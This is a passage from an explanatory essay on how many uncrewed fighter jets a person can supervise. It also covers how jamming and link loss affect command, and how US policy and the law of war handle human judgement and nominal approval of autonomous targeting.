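If giving an aircraft an order takes time *o*, and the aircraft then works unattended for time *a*, one person could manage at most 1 + *a*/*o* aircraft, a number researchers call the fan-out. With invented figures of 20 seconds for an order and 80 seconds of unattended work, each aircraft takes 20% of the person's time and the fan-out is five. Five aircraft would take up all of the person's time, so if two need attention at once, one has to wait, and the delays soon accumulate.

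Stephanie Guerlain and Missy Cummings, the former Navy pilot who dismissed the AlphaDogfight result, had earlier studied how many missiles one person can supervise. For *Developing Operator Capacity Estimates for Supervisory Control of Autonomous Vehicles* (2007), they had 42 US Navy personnel supervise 8, 12 or 16 simulated missiles in flight and redirect them to urgent targets while doing other tasks. With 16 missiles, the participants' performance and understanding of the situation were significantly worse. Cummings and Guerlain suggested that performance starts to suffer when a person is busy more than about 70% of the time.

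The 70% limit is a more useful guide to how many uncrewed fighters one person could command than the twelve missiles are. The missiles flew themselves towards fixed kinds of task, and nobody was shooting at the people at the screens. Suppose each uncrewed jet takes 20% of a person's time. A pilot who spends 30% flying their own fighter would have 40% left within the limit, enough to command two jets. An officer on the ground with nothing to fly could manage three.

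By the same arithmetic, a pilot commanding eight jets could give each only 5% of their time. If an order took 20 seconds, each jet would then have to work unattended for 380 seconds, nearly three times the 133 seconds it takes two fighters to meet. The pilot would in effect give each jet one order before the fight and none during it. Even with three jets, each would have to work unattended for 130 seconds.

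With simpler controls, an order might take 5 seconds instead of 20, and a pilot could then give each of eight jets a new order every 100 seconds and stay within the limit. The number of jets a pilot can direct therefore depends as much on the controls, which concern Cropsey, as on the AI's skill. But the calculation assumes that all jets need attention at a steady rate, and in a real fight several would probably need it at once.

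### When the enemy jams the link

Radio signals weaken with the square of distance. If a commander and a jammer transmit with equal power, and the aircraft's antenna receives both equally well, then:

signal / jamming = (distance to jammer / distance to commander)²

Suppose the jammer is 100 kilometres from an uncrewed jet. A commander in a fighter 20 kilometres from the jet gets through, because the commander's signal arrives 25 times as strong as the jamming. The signal from a ground station 300 kilometres away arrives only a ninth as strong as the jamming. Engineers can make a signal more likely to get through by using narrow beams and changing frequency rapidly, and the enemy can respond with a more powerful jammer.

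The Earth's curvature also gives a commander in the air a longer radio range than one on the ground. By the radar horizon formula given earlier, a ground antenna 20 metres high can reach a jet flying at 500 metres from at most about 110 kilometres away, while a fighter at 9,000 metres can reach it from about 480 kilometres. A satellite link avoids this limit, but an enemy can jam it too.

When a link fails, the jet might go home, carry on with its task or finish an attack that a person has already approved. The best choice depends on how quickly the approval goes out of date. In June 2025 Ukraine attacked Russian airfields with small drones whose operators picked the target groups on their screens. Just Security reports that the drones could adjust course and choose among the targets even after losing the radio signal. Parked bombers don't move, so a minute-old approval is usually still good.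 A fighter flying at 300 metres per second covers 18 kilometres in that minute, and if the jet has lost track of it, the next aircraft it finds may be a different one.

Communications will often be unreliable against a well-equipped enemy. War on the Rocks argues that autonomous weapons are increasingly critical because American forces may have to fight in the Indo-Pacific without reliable communications. The orders people give before take-off would then matter more, since they might have no chance to revise them.

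### Whether a person has to be aboard

A person can command an aircraft from its cockpit, from another aircraft or from the ground. The radio delays below cover a command and its reply, but not the time computers and people take at each end.

| | In the aircraft | In another aircraft, 50 km away | On the ground, 300 km away |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Delay** | No radio delay | Under 1 ms | 2 ms by direct radio, about 480 ms by high-orbit satellite |
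| **Jamming** | Can block outside information but not the controls | Harder over a short distance | Easier over a long distance |
| **View of the scene** | Own eyes and sensors | Own sensors, plus whatever the jet sends | Often the widest picture, but all of it depends on links |
| **Risk to life** | Highest | Lower if the commander stays back | Lowest, though enemies also attack bases |

The satellite delay comes from the distance signals travel. A satellite in the usual high orbit is about 36,000 kilometres up, so each message travels at least 72,000 kilometres, and a message and its reply take about 0.48 seconds in total. That is close to a young adult's choice reaction time, and a jet flying at 300 metres per second covers 144 metres in that time. The delay would seriously handicap someone steering a jet by hand in a dogfight, but not someone telling it to guard a tanker.

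The case for a cockpit is weak if software can steer and people only give broad orders. A commander in a nearby fighter can keep a short, strong link to the aircraft that goes first into danger without flying in it. However, that commander has the least attention to spare, because they also have a fighter to fly. The enemy may also be able to locate the fighter from its transmissions. An air force can choose differently for different aircraft.

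The case for a pilot aboard is still strongest for an aircraft carrying nuclear missiles, as discussed earlier. A patrol jet that loses contact can usually hold its fire and leave, although this might expose the tanker it was guarding.

### After a fight

People have hours or days to study a loss, and what they learn can change every later fight. Suppose an air force normally loses two jets in every 100 flights and then loses five in the next 100. If the losses are independent, chance alone would produce five or more about 5% of the time, so the five losses are only weak evidence of a new enemy tactic. The air force could lose five more jets while waiting for another 100 flights. An analyst could get much better evidence from the same losses by finding that all five jets turned towards the same unfamiliar radar signal before the enemy hit them.

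The Go program KataGo is a useful precedent. Retraining stopped the original ring attack but not its variations, so people had to study the program's losses again. Software may well become better than analysts at finding patterns in flight recordings, but it can search only what the aircraft recorded, and someone has to question whether the simulator reproduces the enemy's new tactic.

Retraining an agent to counter a new enemy tactic can make it worse at something else. Engineers loaded revised agents into the X-62A within hours, but a few test flights cannot show that a new version still attacks fewer than one friendly aircraft in 10,000. Someone has to decide whether the enemy's tactic is dangerous enough to justify using a barely tested version.

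Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes a draft defence bill that would help with this work. The bill would create a database of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses, which is much of the information missing from comparisons between people and machines. It would also require the Pentagon's operational testing office to check that weapons work against "adaptive adversaries". But the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

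Nobody has fully settled who would be in charge of passing on the lessons. The same draft recommends a new command for robotics and autonomous systems, whose duties would include training and doctrine. Separately, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command in the autumn. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that two months later officials set a timetable for working out the plan.

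### What US policy requires

The Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) contains the main American rules, which cover autonomous functions in both crewed and uncrewed armed aircraft. Besides the "appropriate levels" of human judgement mentioned earlier, it requires people who authorise or operate the weapons to take appropriate care and follow the law of war. The weapons must also have proved reliable in realistic conditions. According to Breaking Defense, the 2023 version added a flowchart for reviewing new weapons and a working group to help officials through the process, but no major new limits.

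The directive does not define "appropriate levels". Just Security notes that American diplomats told the United Nations in 2016 that the vagueness was deliberate, because the right level depends on the environment. That is reasonable, since a Phalanx gunner and a bomber crew face different problems, but the vagueness also makes it hard to say when anyone has broken the rule.

The policy may have changed since June 2026, when President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year (White House, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, 2026). The memorandum requires AI systems to be controllable, defined as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action. A system might meet that definition if its crew is too late to prevent one wrong shot but can prevent the next. The memorandum also holds commanders accountable, but that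 passage covers censorship, bias, surveillance and civil liberties, not mistaken targets.

Senator Ruben Gallego objected to the pace a week later in a letter to Hegseth. Gallego (2026) asked what would protect troops and allies if a fast rewrite shortened testing or reduced commanders' ability to exercise judgement. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reports that the update was due in early September. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the deadline, so the 2023 requirements may be out of date.

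The Senate committee's draft would write more detailed requirements into law. Operators would have to be able to supervise a system, stop it and take manual control, and the system would have to record the data and logic behind its choice of targets. The draft would also forbid using AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. It otherwise supports lethal autonomous weapons and urges the Pentagon to make the most of them. Price (2026) reports in *U.S. military forges ahead on autonomous weaponry* that Congress was still considering safeguards in late October.

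Written rules also work only if people follow them. In October, a congressional watchdog reported officials as saying that Pentagon AI projects do not always closely follow the department's own guidelines (Eisner, 2026, *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*).

### Responsibility and nominal approval

Human Rights Watch (2023) calls human judgement essential for complying with the laws of war. The rule of proportionality requires weighing harm to civilians against military gain. Software can estimate both, but they have no common unit, so someone has to judge how much harm is too much. The law places that duty on people, and only people can be held responsible for failing to meet it.

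War on the Rocks places the judgement earlier, when a person authorises force before deploying the weapon. Both arguments can lead to a human decision, but they differ on whether that decision still holds when the weapon arrives. Just Security gives the example of a brigade that launches a swarm of drones at a tank formation that scouts found 20 minutes earlier. The tanks scatter before the drones arrive. If the drones then hunt for single tanks and attack unlawfully, it is unclear whether the commander who approved the attack on the original formation is responsible.

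How long an approval stays valid depends on how quickly the scene can change. A tank driving at 40 kilometres per hour for 20 minutes could be anywhere in a circle of about 560 square kilometres, which may also contain vehicles the commander never considered. An approval to attack a fighter could become equally doubtful within a minute. Authorising a weapon in advance therefore works best for a short time, over a small area, and against targets that are unlikely to be confused with anything harmless.

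Requiring approval at the last moment has a different weakness. A person who has no time or separate information may do little more than confirm the machine's choice, as John Hawley found with Patriot crews. The odds formula used earlier for a classifier's flags can also measure how much an approval adds:

odds after approval = odds before × (share of right recommendations approved / share of wrong ones approved)

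Half of the targets that the earlier classifier flagged as hostile were hostile. If a supervisor approves 95% of the correct flags and 65% of the wrong ones, an approved target has a 59% chance of being hostile. If the supervisor still approves 95% of the correct flags but only 10% of the wrong ones, the chance rises to 90%. A supervisor who approves every flag provides no real check, and the chance stays at 50%.

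An air force could estimate these shares by mixing known friendly tracks into exercises and recording what each supervisor approved, how long they took and what else they could see. If the ratio were close to one, the air force would have to give supervisors more time or better information, or stop counting their approval as a safeguard. It could still hold responsible the commander who chose to use the system.

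### What better AI would erode

People have some roles because evidence shows they do the work well, so a better machine could replace them in those roles. They have others because of law or values, and a machine's success rate does not settle whether people should keep those.

| Contribution | Main basis | Would better AI erode it? |
|---|---|---|
| Setting aims and priorities | Values | Very little, though forecasts could inform them |
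| Setting weapons limits and protected areas | Law and values | Partly, because software could draft and test the limits |
| Setting conditions for more automation | Law and values | Partly, because reliable systems would justify looser conditions |
| Deciding whether to engage | Evidence, law and values | Yes as a check on accuracy, but not as a legal duty |
| Reassigning aircraft | Evidence, mostly indirect | Yes, probably soon |
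| Calling off an attack | Evidence, law and values | Partly, because software could notice errors sooner |
| Studying losses and new tactics | Evidence | Yes, for much of the analysis |
| Directing retraining and approving new versions | Evidence and policy | Partly, because someone must still accept the risk |
| Answering for the result | Law and values | No, unless the law changes |

Deciding whether to engage is the hardest of these tasks to classify. Present evidence favours a person who has separate information and minutes to use it, but software may eventually gather and weigh that information better. If it does, an air force would have to choose between making fewer mistaken attacks and having a person decide on every attack. Anyone who still preferred the human decision ought to say how many extra mistakes they would accept to keep it.
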